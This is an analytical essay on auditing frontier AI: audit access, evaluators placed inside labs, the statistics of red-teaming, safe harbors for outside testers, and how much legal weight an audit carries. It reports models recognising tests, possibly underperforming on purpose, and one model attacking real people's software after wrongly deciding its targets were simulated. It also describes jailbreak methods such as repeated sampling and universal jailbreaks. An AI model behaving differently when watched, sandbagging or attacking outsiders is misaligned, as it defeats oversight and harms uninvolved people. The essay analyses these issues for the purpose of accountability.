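The best way to catch a company that gives the auditor a specially well-behaved version is to compare that version with the one the public uses. An auditor can send the same questions to both and look for differences in the pattern of answers. If the audited copy of the health chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2 of 200 conversations and the public service does so in 30 of 200, the gap is far too large to be chance. Brundage and colleagues include this kind of comparison at AAL-2. The comparison has to continue after the audit, because the company can replace the public version at any time.

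Unannounced checks make it harder for a company to choose when it is tested. For a public chatbot, testers can simply use ordinary accounts without telling the company, much as the West Virginia team took its equipment onto the road. For internal systems, the auditor needs a right to arrive at short notice. Developers can reasonably complain that surprise visits disrupt work, but collecting one day's logs shouldn't take much of anyone's time.

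A company can make changes to its records detectable. When it creates a log, software computes a short digital fingerprint of it, and an outside body stores the fingerprint. If someone later alters the log, its fingerprint will no longer match the stored one. The outside body never has to see the log, so trade secrets stay protected. However, the fingerprint can't show that the log was accurate or complete in the first place, so the auditor also needs to pick records at random from the whole collection, account for the company's computing power, and hear from employees who know what is missing.

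A company may still refuse to give an auditor some information. Brundage and colleagues propose that if the company doesn't adequately justify the refusal, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards provide. Without such a rule, a company could protect itself best by withholding its most damaging document.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Evaluators placed inside a company can see how people work between audits, which makes it harder for the company to show them only what it chooses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for frontier developers to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how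 it trains its models.

That September essay committed Anthropic to the idea. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed embedded evaluators as one of five principles for federal legislation. Testing and auditing were a separate principle, so the evaluators would add to audits rather than replace them. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the proposals as coolly received outside Anthropic. A California bill reported in December would also place evaluators inside laboratories.

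Anthropic has begun giving six METR employees access to its internal AI tools, along with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto, though Anthropic can still redact some sensitive material.

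A resident auditor could learn much more than a visiting one. A visiting auditor has to request documents and may not know which ones exist. A resident auditor can hear over lunch that a second team got a worse result, ask for the result, and see whether it reaches the person who approves the release.

Six evaluators can't read everything, though. Anthropic's larger search for incidents flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. Six people each reading 100 a day for 250 working days would get through 150,000, or less than 2%. Anthropic used Claude to review the flagged transcripts. Evaluators will probably need AI help too, and if they use the company's own model, they will be relying on the model they are supposed to check.

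In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

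Working in the same office could strengthen such ties. The banking precedent is less comforting than Amodei's comparison suggests. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision. He found that supervisors were too deferential to banks and often afraid to speak up. The banks neither paid nor chose these supervisors, so formal independence was not enough to prevent deference.

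METR's public criticism of Anthropic is evidence against the strongest version of this worry, but most of that criticism predates the resident arrangement. Capture, if it happens, would probably develop over years, as evaluators come to see the company's difficulties from the inside and start accepting its explanations. Rotating the evaluators regularly would help, but it would remove people who know the systems. A better safeguard may be to have the residents collect evidence and a second team that has never worked in the building judge it.

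The public also depends more on evaluators as their access deepens. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions, but outsiders could not check its reasoning. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even experts who had seen it remained uncertain.

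A statute could fix the problem of revocable authority by having a regulator appoint the evaluators and letting only the regulator remove them. A company then couldn't end their access over an unfavorable report. Such a statute would also answer Karpf (2026), who asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether an industry should police itself. Karpf points out that Amodei wants to slow a race that his own company is currently winning.

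### Security and trade secrets

Developers have a serious objection to all this access, because every outsider with sensitive information is another target for thieves, and a stolen model can run without its safeguards. Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March they stole one of its access keys for public models, and in May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

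The objection is strongest against sending material to an auditor's own computers. An evaluator who works in the company's building on a monitored company laptop adds much less risk, and almost never needs to take away a copy of the weights. Brundage and colleagues also suggest dividing the work so that no auditor sees everything, and testing models in sealed computing environments, which can prevent the company from watching the tests and the auditor from copying the model. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such an environment, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

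Trade secrets raise a different problem, because one audit firm may work for several competitors. An evaluator who learns a valuable training method at one company can't forget it at the next, however honest they are. A partial solution is the "clean team" used in mergers, which may study the other company's confidential data before the deal closes if its members stay out of decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict. AI auditors could accept similar limits, along with confidentiality duties and penalties for leaks. But the field has few specialists, and keeping each of them away from a client's rivals would make the shortage worse.

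Companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems. This weakens any claim that outside access is impossible in principle, though a training method that rivals could copy within weeks may need tighter protection than a set of accounts. A developer with a real secret can usually let the auditor inspect it on the developer's premises. Refusing to show it to anyone, under any conditions, is much harder to justify on security grounds.

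## What a red-team test can prove, and who may run one

Good access lets testers examine the right model, but a failure still proves more than a clean result. If a chatbot tells a user with chest pain to stay home even once, it can give that advice, no matter how many good answers it gives to other people. Testers who never see the bad answer may have asked the wrong questions or stopped too early.

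Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that people often use red-teaming as an "existence proof". It finds examples of bad behavior, including unexpected kinds, without measuring how common they are. A company that presents a clean red-team report in its defense is using it to show that failures are rare, which is harder to show.

### How much a clean result rules out

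Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, and testers hold n independent conversations of the same kind. The chance that they see no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, statisticians usually look for the p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the testers would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

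After 3,000 clean conversations, the upper bound is therefore 0.1%. If the chatbot holds ten million such conversations, that bound allows anywhere from zero to 10,000 failures. To lower the bound to one in a million, the testers would need three million clean conversations. The red team in the health chatbot example held only 200 conversations, so even if every one had gone well, the bound would have been 1.5%.

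The conversations also have to be independent. If the testers wrote 30 questions and reworded each one 100 times, they would have 3,000 conversations. But if the chatbot treats all the rewordings of a question alike, they have tested only 30 cases, and the bound is 10%.

### Attackers do not sample at random

The 3/n bound also assumes that future users will choose their words much as the testers did. An attacker looks for words that work.

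The crudest method is to keep asking the same question. Suppose a model answers a dangerous biology question once in a thousand attempts. Someone who asks once will almost certainly get a refusal, but an attacker whose software asks 3,000 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one answer.

Chouldechova and colleagues tried this on Llama 2, an older Meta model, using 160 prompts that an earlier study had classed as harmful. There, the model had complied with 31% of the prompts when asked once. When Chouldechova's team submitted each prompt 50 times, at a setting that makes answers more random, the model complied at least once with 83% of them. The best of the earlier study's 17 more elaborate attack methods had reached 88%. The two teams judged success slightly differently, so the comparison is rough, but repeating the prompts seems to have achieved most of what the elaborate methods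 did.

A skilled attacker can learn from each refusal and may eventually find a phrase that gets past the safeguards every time. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would almost certainly miss that phrase, and once someone posts it online, people can cause the failure as often as they want. The 0.1% bound was correct for the kind of conversations the testers sampled, but it doesn't apply to conversations that use the phrase.

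For deliberate attacks, the effort required is often more informative than a failure rate. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's testers once needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. With a later generation of models they needed several hours, roughly a 40-fold improvement. But if the testers had stopped after an hour, they could have truthfully reported that they found no universal jailbreak in the later model.

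### Why success rates from different tests don't compare

Companies also use red-team results to claim that a model is safer than its predecessor or a rival's product. These comparisons can matter legally because Europe's code of practice lets a developer skip outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which generally counts goals achieved rather than successful attacks. If a tester tries 392 times to get instructions for a phishing website and succeeds once, many studies record the goal as achieved. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that differences in what studies count make many published comparisons meaningless.

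Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a study that compared two ways of attacking the same model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the study's researchers collected 392 answers to each harmful request, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. For the second, they collected one answer. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the first method would probably have looked better even if it was no more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

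Errors in judging the answers can also make equally safe systems score differently. Testers often use a second AI model to classify whether each attack succeeded. Suppose two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and the judging model classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. For the first system, it flags 76% of the harmful answers and 16% of the harmless ones. For the second, it flags 90% and 30%. The measured success rates are then 46% and 60%, although the true rate is 50% for both. In a similar real case, researchers found that their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

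Some tests also count harmless answers to harmless requests as failures. The 160 prompts used on Llama 2 included one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Another ten were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of these would clearly break the rules and answering two clearly would not, while the other seven were borderline. A model that answers such questions may get a bad score for being helpful, and a company could improve the score by making the model refuse ordinary requests more often.

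Feffer and colleagues had already raised the wider problem in 2024. They found that red-teaming exercises differed in their purpose, what they tested, who did the testing and what happened afterward. They warned that treating red-teaming as an answer to every AI risk came close to "security theater". The newer criticism is more specific and therefore easier to act on. Testers can compare two systems fairly if they make the same number of attempts at the same requests on both, and check samples of the judge's decisions on each.

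### What a usable report has to state

A reader can only tell what a red-team result proves if the report describes how the testers got it. For the health chatbot, a useful report might contain the following:

| What to state | In the health chatbot example | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| The threat | Users with heart attack symptoms who want to avoid the hospital, not users trying to trick the chatbot | Whether the result says anything about deliberate attacks |
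| The version and settings | The planned update, with the same filters that users will get on April 1 | Whether the testers tried the product that people used |
| The testers' skill, tools and time | Six testers, including two nurses, working for two weeks without automated tools | Whether a more skilled or patient tester would have found more |
| The success criterion | The chatbot fails to recommend emergency care at once; two doctors judge each transcript separately | Whether "failure" means a dangerous answer or a poorly worded one |
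| All attempts, including failed ones | 200 conversations, one attempt at each, with 30 dangerous answers | Whether 30 failures came from 200 attempts or 20,000 |
| Repairs and retests | The same 200 conversations on the repaired version, plus 200 new ones that its engineers haven't seen | Whether the company fixed the problem or only the examples in the report |

The success criterion should be set before testing starts. Otherwise the company can look at an embarrassing transcript and decide it wasn't a failure.

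Nobody can calculate a success rate without a record of the failed attempts, which are easy to leave out because they seem uninformative. Recording failures also helps later testers avoid repeating work and see which approaches nobody has tried. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often define success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the accompanying code. They usually couldn't correct the figures afterward unless the original researchers had kept very detailed records.

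A company may have good reasons not to publish every detail, since a working attack on a biological weapons filter is dangerous. It can still give an auditor the full record. If the company's lawyers keep a red-team report under privilege, the report might meet every requirement in the table and still not help an injured user.

### When the model suspects a test

Unlike Volkswagen's cars, AI models often recognize a test without anyone programming them to. In one test of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the UK AI Security Institute found that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技.

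Other models can also tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from both and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 76% of the time, and the best would 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The study measured whether models can recognize a test when asked, not how often they think about it unprompted or change their behavior as a result.

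If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a clean result is much weaker evidence. In the worst case, the model always behaves well when it considers that it might be in a test. If that happens in 96% of test conversations, only 120 of 3,000 clean conversations show how the model acts when it suspects nothing. The upper bound on its failure rate in that state rises from 0.1% to 2.5%, or 250,000 failures in ten million such conversations.

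Real models are probably not that calculating, and the effect can go either way. Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave worse in a test because it thinks its actions have no consequences, or deliberately underperform to hide an ability. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 models harmful requests and varied how the prompt described the situation. On average, the models complied with 18% of the plain requests and 13% of those that mentioned a grader, which supports the researchers' warning that test results can be an "optimistic upper bound" on safety. But compliance was slightly lower still, at 12%, when the prompt described the situation as real, and one model's compliance rose by 30 percentage points when the prompt called the situation hypothetical. Telling a model that a situation is real may not have the same effect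 as a real situation, so a tester can't use these results to correct a score by adding or subtracting a few points.

The evidence on models' statements about being tested is also mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models whose output stated that they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test. The decision was reasonable because the evaluator didn't know enough to give a clean assessment.

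A company should not be able to dismiss a bad result just by showing that the model thought it was in a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

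Red-team testers should also report how the model's suspicion of being tested affected the result, if they can find out. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a significant choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for giving little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. A tester with access to a model's activations could try suppressing the signs of suspicion and repeating the test. An outsider with an ordinary account can't do that, but can collect real users' conversations, which aren't tests.

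### The legal risks of testing without permission

An outside tester who wants to repeat the health chatbot conversations may also have to worry about legal action from the company. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes several risks under American law.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses its computers without authorization or goes beyond the access it granted. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical controls on access to copyrighted works. Neither law was written with chatbots in mind, and it is unclear how far they cover someone with a valid account who types a clever prompt. A researcher may not be able to afford the lawsuit that would settle the question. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued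 that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

A company's terms of service create a more immediate problem, because they usually forbid users from trying to produce harmful content or get around safeguards, and a red-teamer has to do both. The company can then close the researcher's account without going to court. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended the account of an artist investigating whether the system copied existing works, and gave no warning or explanation. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

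These risks affect which flaws the public learns about. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers chose tamer subjects or shared findings only with close contacts. Much of the research focused on models such as Meta's Llama, which people can download and test on their own computers without risking an account. A product with few published flaws may therefore be safe, or its owner may have discouraged people from looking. These observations come from informal discussions among Longpre's group and their colleagues, so they can't show how common the problem was. The group also spoke mostly to people who did the research anyway, and may have missed those who were put off entirely.

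### The proposed safe harbor for testers

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two public commitments to researchers acting in good faith.

The first is a legal safe harbor, in which the company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules for finding and reporting flaws. It would treat their work as authorized under the computer-misuse law, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms of service that would prohibit the research. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the work was done in good faith.

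The second is a technical safe harbor, which protects the researcher's account. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith research, even if the findings could hurt its business. It would offer independent review of applications for research access and a transparent way to appeal a suspension, and it would reinstate researchers it had wrongly penalized.

In return, researchers would stay within the agreed scope, avoid harming users or reading their data, report flaws promptly, and keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. The company could not be the only judge of good faith. Longpre and colleagues criticize Meta and Anthropic for keeping that decision to themselves in their policies at the time, because protection is weak if the company can withdraw it from a critic.

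A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal charges. Generating certain images is illegal in some places even for a red-teamer, so only a government can protect people who run that kind of test.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), a follow-up proposal, recommends a standard form on which researchers would identify the system, describe the flaw, explain how to reproduce it and name the policy it violates. For harmful outputs, they would also include statistics on how often the outputs appear. Companies would pay rewards, called "flaw bounties", for reports of safety flaws as well as security holes. A central body, the Disclosure Coordination Center, would pass each report to every company affected. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the rest exposed.

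The usual 90-day delay suits some flaws better than others. Publishing a universal jailbreak before the company has fixed it helps attackers. But if a chatbot tells people with chest pain to rest, publishing that flaw mostly helps its users, who can stop relying on it. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an independent evaluator, reflects this difference by separating security vulnerabilities, which Transluce reports to the developer in advance, from "behavioral flaws", which include most of the problems it studies. The policy follows an AI Evaluator Forum standard that requires evaluators to publish rules of this kind.

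### What companies and lawmakers have adopted

OpenAI acted first, extending its existing safe harbor for security researchers to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal. Longpre and colleagues thought the wording still left some doubt about what the safe harbor covered.

In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting security flaws, introduced a voluntary, standardized safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorized research and to support researchers if others do, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026). CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of outside research. OpenAI chose the members of its red-team network and decided which tests to commission from them. Anthropic's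 disclosure policy defined good-faith research as testing solely to find a reportable vulnerability, so a study of a model's bad medical advice might not qualify. The policy also asked researchers to coordinate with the company before publishing.

US law gives testers limited protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy against charging people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. But HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy also applies only to prosecutors, so a company can still sue a researcher or close their account.

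The new state laws on frontier AI focus on developers. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills in seven states, including those enacted in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills impose no liability on researchers, but they also contain no safe harbor for authorized security research that uses a frontier model. The paper is about people who use a model to test other systems, not people who test the model itself. Disclose.io is concerned that developers with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks will refuse more requests from legitimate researchers.

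Connecticut's law comes closest to addressing this. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorization or beyond what the owner granted, so an authorized test is not a cyberattack. But the definition doesn't stop a developer from treating the test as misuse and closing the tester's account.

### Protecting the tester or protecting the company

A safe harbor for testers has almost the opposite effect from one for companies, because it can give an injured user more evidence without changing the company's liability for the injury. Suppose a university researcher repeats the 200 health conversations and gets 30 dangerous answers. The safe harbor lets her publish the result without losing her account or being sued, and the injured user's lawyer can call her as an expert.

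A safe harbor for companies may encourage more testing, but it does so by reducing what they owe if people get hurt. Texas, for example, already gives companies a defense for some problems they discover through red-teaming. A politician who promises a "safe harbor for red-teaming" could mean protection for companies or for outside testers. Lawmakers could also link the two by giving a company legal credit for its own tests only if it lets outsiders run theirs.

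The main objection to protecting testers is that someone who wants to build a weapon could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that this claim would not be enough, because the protection would depend on the person's conduct. Someone who extracted dangerous instructions and told nobody would break the reporting rules and lose the protection. Criminal law would still apply, and companies would keep their duty to prevent misuse. The present rules also do little to stop malicious users, who ignore the terms of service, while they discourage honest researchers who might find the same flaws first.

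This is a convincing defense of the legal safe harbor, because a company can decide whether to sue after the event. The technical safe harbor is harder to defend, because a malicious user may already have the instructions by the time anyone reviews the account's activity, and could even file a flaw report as cover.

Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to handle this. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, give them access keys that the company can trace, and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, the company could suspend a suspicious account at once and restore it if an independent reviewer found the research genuine. Prior approval makes more sense for tests involving biological weapons, where a single answer could do great harm. For tests of health advice, an appeal should usually be enough if the reviewer acts quickly. If a researcher waits three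 months to get her account back, the company may have replaced the model she was testing.

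## What a clean audit is worth in court

If the injured user sues the health chatbot's company, the company will want the court to hear about its clean audit. Depending on the law, that audit might have no effect or end the case. Lawmakers have proposed almost every level of protection in between, and California and Connecticut both considered strong protection before settling for much less.

### Five possible effects

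The table below lists the possible legal effects from weakest to strongest.

| Legal effect | What it would mean in a case like the chatbot user's | Where lawmakers have used or proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | The jury never hears about the audit | Connecticut's pilot program, in cases the state brings |
| Evidence of care | The jury weighs the audit with everything else | California's SB 813 as signed; Connecticut's pilot program, in injury cases |
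| Rebuttable presumption | The user has to overcome an assumption that the company was careful | An earlier version of SB 813; Colorado's 2024 AI law |
| Affirmative defense | The company wins if it proves it held a valid certificate | SB 813 in 2025; Texas, for certain violations |
| Immunity | The claim fails even if the company was careless | An Illinois bill, SB 3444 |

An affirmative defense protects a company more than a presumption of care does, even though the company has to prove it. Strong evidence of carelessness can defeat the presumption, but not a defense that rests on holding a certificate. Defenses and immunity are harder to tell apart, because immunity usually comes with conditions too. The main practical difference is that, if the conditions for immunity are easy to show, a judge can dismiss the case before the user's lawyer obtains any internal documents.

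Presumptions also vary widely in strength. In an ordinary civil case, the user has to show that carelessness was more likely than not. If the evidence makes it 65% likely, the user wins, and would probably still win against a presumption that the same level of proof can overcome. But if the statute requires "clear and convincing" evidence, which lawyers often put at around 75%, the user loses with the same evidence.

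### The ordinary rule

Where no statute sets the effect of an audit, American courts apply a rule about industry custom. The best-known case concerns two tugboats, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, which were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs had taken shelter after hearing weather reports by radio, but these two had no working receivers. Their owner could fairly reply that few tug companies supplied receivers.

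Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court in 1932, still found the tugs at fault, because a radio was cheap and would have kept the barges in port. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts must decide in the end what care requires.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law, treats following a custom or a safety statute as evidence of care. But a jury can still find the company negligent if a reasonable company would have done more. The rule for defective products is similar.

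Hand's reasoning fits frontier AI well. A handful of companies write their own safety frameworks and watch what their competitors do, so the whole industry could neglect the same precaution. A clean audit against the industry's usual standard would then show only that the company was no worse than the others. But departing from custom is still evidence of carelessness, so if most developers start hiring outside auditors, one that refuses may have to explain why.

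Medicine is a partial exception. In many states, a doctor who followed accepted professional practice has usually met the legal standard. Courts defer to doctors partly because medicine has long training, licensing and settled methods. AI auditing has few of these so far, which would weaken any request by AI developers for the same treatment.

Under the ordinary rule, the value of an audit depends on what it tested and when. An audit that tested the April version of the chatbot on questions about chest pain would be good evidence of care. An audit that checked a written procedure in January would show very little about the April release. The danger is that judges won't examine these details, as they often didn't with employers' grievance procedures.

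### California drops the shield

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 originally offered developers much more protection. The law firm Pillsbury described the 2025 bill as a "certification shield". The attorney general would designate private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, for renewable three-year terms. A developer certified by one of them would have an affirmative defense against claims for personal injury or property damage, unless the harm resulted from intentional misconduct.

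That exception was narrow. The chatbot's company released its update after its own testers had advised against it, which a jury might well call reckless. But the company didn't intend to hurt anyone, so the defense could have protected it.

The legislature weakened the protection in stages. At some point the bill evidently contained a rebuttable presumption instead, since a cost estimate quoted in the Senate's floor analysis of January 2026 refers to one. According to the estimate, the presumption could make trials more complex, and each eight-hour court day costs about $10,500. But by the time of the analysis, its list of the bill's provisions included no protection from liability.

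Removing the shield satisfied neither side. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, still opposed the bill in January, and so did the California Chamber of Commerce. TechNet, an industry group, complained that the framework lacked "clear incentives". The complaint was reasonable, because companies would now pay for a demanding assessment and get little in return.

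The sentence that now sets the audit's legal effect came from the Assembly. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on July 1, lists it among amendments that McNerney had accepted after comments from interested groups. At that point, the bill would still have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI, and asked whether the standards would be advice or "de facto regulatory benchmarks". The final law has no commission and gives the work to the Government Operations Agency.

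The Senate agreed to the final version of the bill by 37 votes to 0 on August 30, 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, so commentary from July that calls the bill dead is out of date. Under the text GovBuddy reproduces, the fact that a company was audited in line with an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case over harm from AI.

This is close to the ordinary rule, so the sentence changes less than its long history might suggest. It should make it easier for a company to get an audit admitted as evidence, and it stops a court from treating the audit as the end of the matter. But the wording leaves several loose ends:

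- It refers to the fact that someone performed an audit and doesn't mention the result. A company that failed its audit could try to claim credit for having had one, though the user's lawyer would surely tell the jury what the auditor found.
- It applies to any audit that follows an identified standard, whoever carries it out. A company that pays more for a designated independent verification organization (IVO) gets no extra legal weight under the text.
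- It is unclear which standards count. The lost commission would have published them. The agency has to publish criteria for IVOs and convene working groups to help identify standards, which is not quite the same task.

The law also creates no liability "solely" for failing to meet a standard, wording that could still let an injured person offer the failure alongside other evidence. The Chamber's worry about benchmarks was therefore partly justified, because a standard can influence a jury without binding the company. SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire an auditor, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary.

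### Connecticut's pilot program

Connecticut's law does not give companies a presumption of compliance. Summaries of the law disagree on this point because of a draft that the state Senate changed in April 2026.

Connecticut's draft bill contained a safe harbor program for businesses that use AI. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research explained that the state would have treated a business that followed an approved program's guidelines as complying with its data privacy and unfair trade practices laws. The business would also have had at least 10 days to correct an alleged violation. The office's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) reports that a Senate amendment then removed the program and added a pilot for independent verification organizations (IVOs). However, *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight (Marmor, Serafino and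 Sisto, 2026), lists the safe harbor and its presumption of compliance among the provisions that the governor signed on May 29.

The signed law, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), contains only the pilot. The legislature also passed *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which repeals the pilot section and replaces it with a very similar one. The new pilot starts on October 1, 2027, three months later than the original, and ends on March 31, 2031.

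The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Each applicant has to name the harms it will check for and propose an acceptable level of risk, a way to measure that risk, and a target. The department can later revoke its approval, for example if a serious flaw in the IVO's methods leads to a verified model causing the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent.

The rules on evidence are more precise than California's. A company may use its verification to argue that it was careful, but only in a private lawsuit over personal injury or property damage that involves a harm within the scope the state approved. If an IVO had verified the health chatbot for data privacy, the jury in the heart damage case would not hear about the verification. In enforcement cases brought by the attorney general or a state agency, the verification is inadmissible and creates no presumption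 or defense.

A company is supposed to lose even this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction that the IVO required. But this exception is poorly drafted, because the Act provides that in those cases the whole rule "shall not apply", including the ban on using the certificate against the state. Read literally, a reckless company might escape the ban and argue that the certificate is admissible under ordinary evidence law. The Connecticut General Assembly's research office sensibly reads the passage as making the evidence inadmissible, and a court would probably agree.

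The judge has to decide whether to admit the certificate before the jury decides whether the company was reckless, which may be the main dispute in the trial. The judge could hold a separate hearing, or admit the certificate and tell the jury to disregard it if they find recklessness, though jurors may struggle to follow that instruction.

Connecticut took a similar approach to hiring software. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*, the same 2026 law clarifies that using an automated tool is no defense to a discrimination claim, but it lets courts consider a company's testing for bias. Employers therefore have a reason to test, though testing doesn't guarantee that they will win in court.

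CBIA, the state's main business association, objected in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* that the pilot does not provide "a true legal safe harbor".

### Defenses for companies that find their own violations

Texas protects some companies that look for problems themselves. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as developing an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defense if it discovered the violation through testing, including red-team testing, or through feedback from others. It also has a defense if it discovered the violation through an internal review and substantially follows a recognized framework for managing AI risks.

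The idea is sensible, because a company that fears punishment for whatever it finds may decide not to look. But the defense fits poorly with the Act's bans. Many of them depend on what the company intended, and a red team can show that a chatbot encourages self-harm without learning whether anyone meant it to. The red-teaming provision also depends on how the company found the violation and doesn't expressly require the company to fix it.

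The chatbot's bad advice probably wouldn't violate the Act, since nobody at the company wanted users to ignore a heart attack. Injured people can still sue in Texas under ordinary negligence or product liability law, but the Texas defense doesn't apply to those claims, so the company couldn't use it to defeat the user's claim however many red-team tests it had run.

Colorado's original AI law, passed in 2024, had a better version of the same defense. The law concerned discrimination in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. To use the defense, a company had to find the violation through red-teaming, feedback or an internal review, correct it, and follow a recognized risk framework. Separately, a company that met its duties under the law would get a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care.

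Colorado's legislature rewrote the 2024 law in May 2026, before it took effect, and the new version applies from January 1, 2027. Marmor and colleagues report that it drops the required risk assessments and instead gives people the right to correct their data and to ask a human to reconsider an adverse decision. Under the 2024 law, a company using AI for such decisions had to carry out those assessments to earn the presumption. The new version relies more on telling people about a decision than on checking the system beforehand.

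### Immunity for publishing a safety report

An Illinois bill would have gone much further. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), is separate from the audit law of nearly the same name that the state enacted in July. It would free a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided the developer published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a report on each new model.

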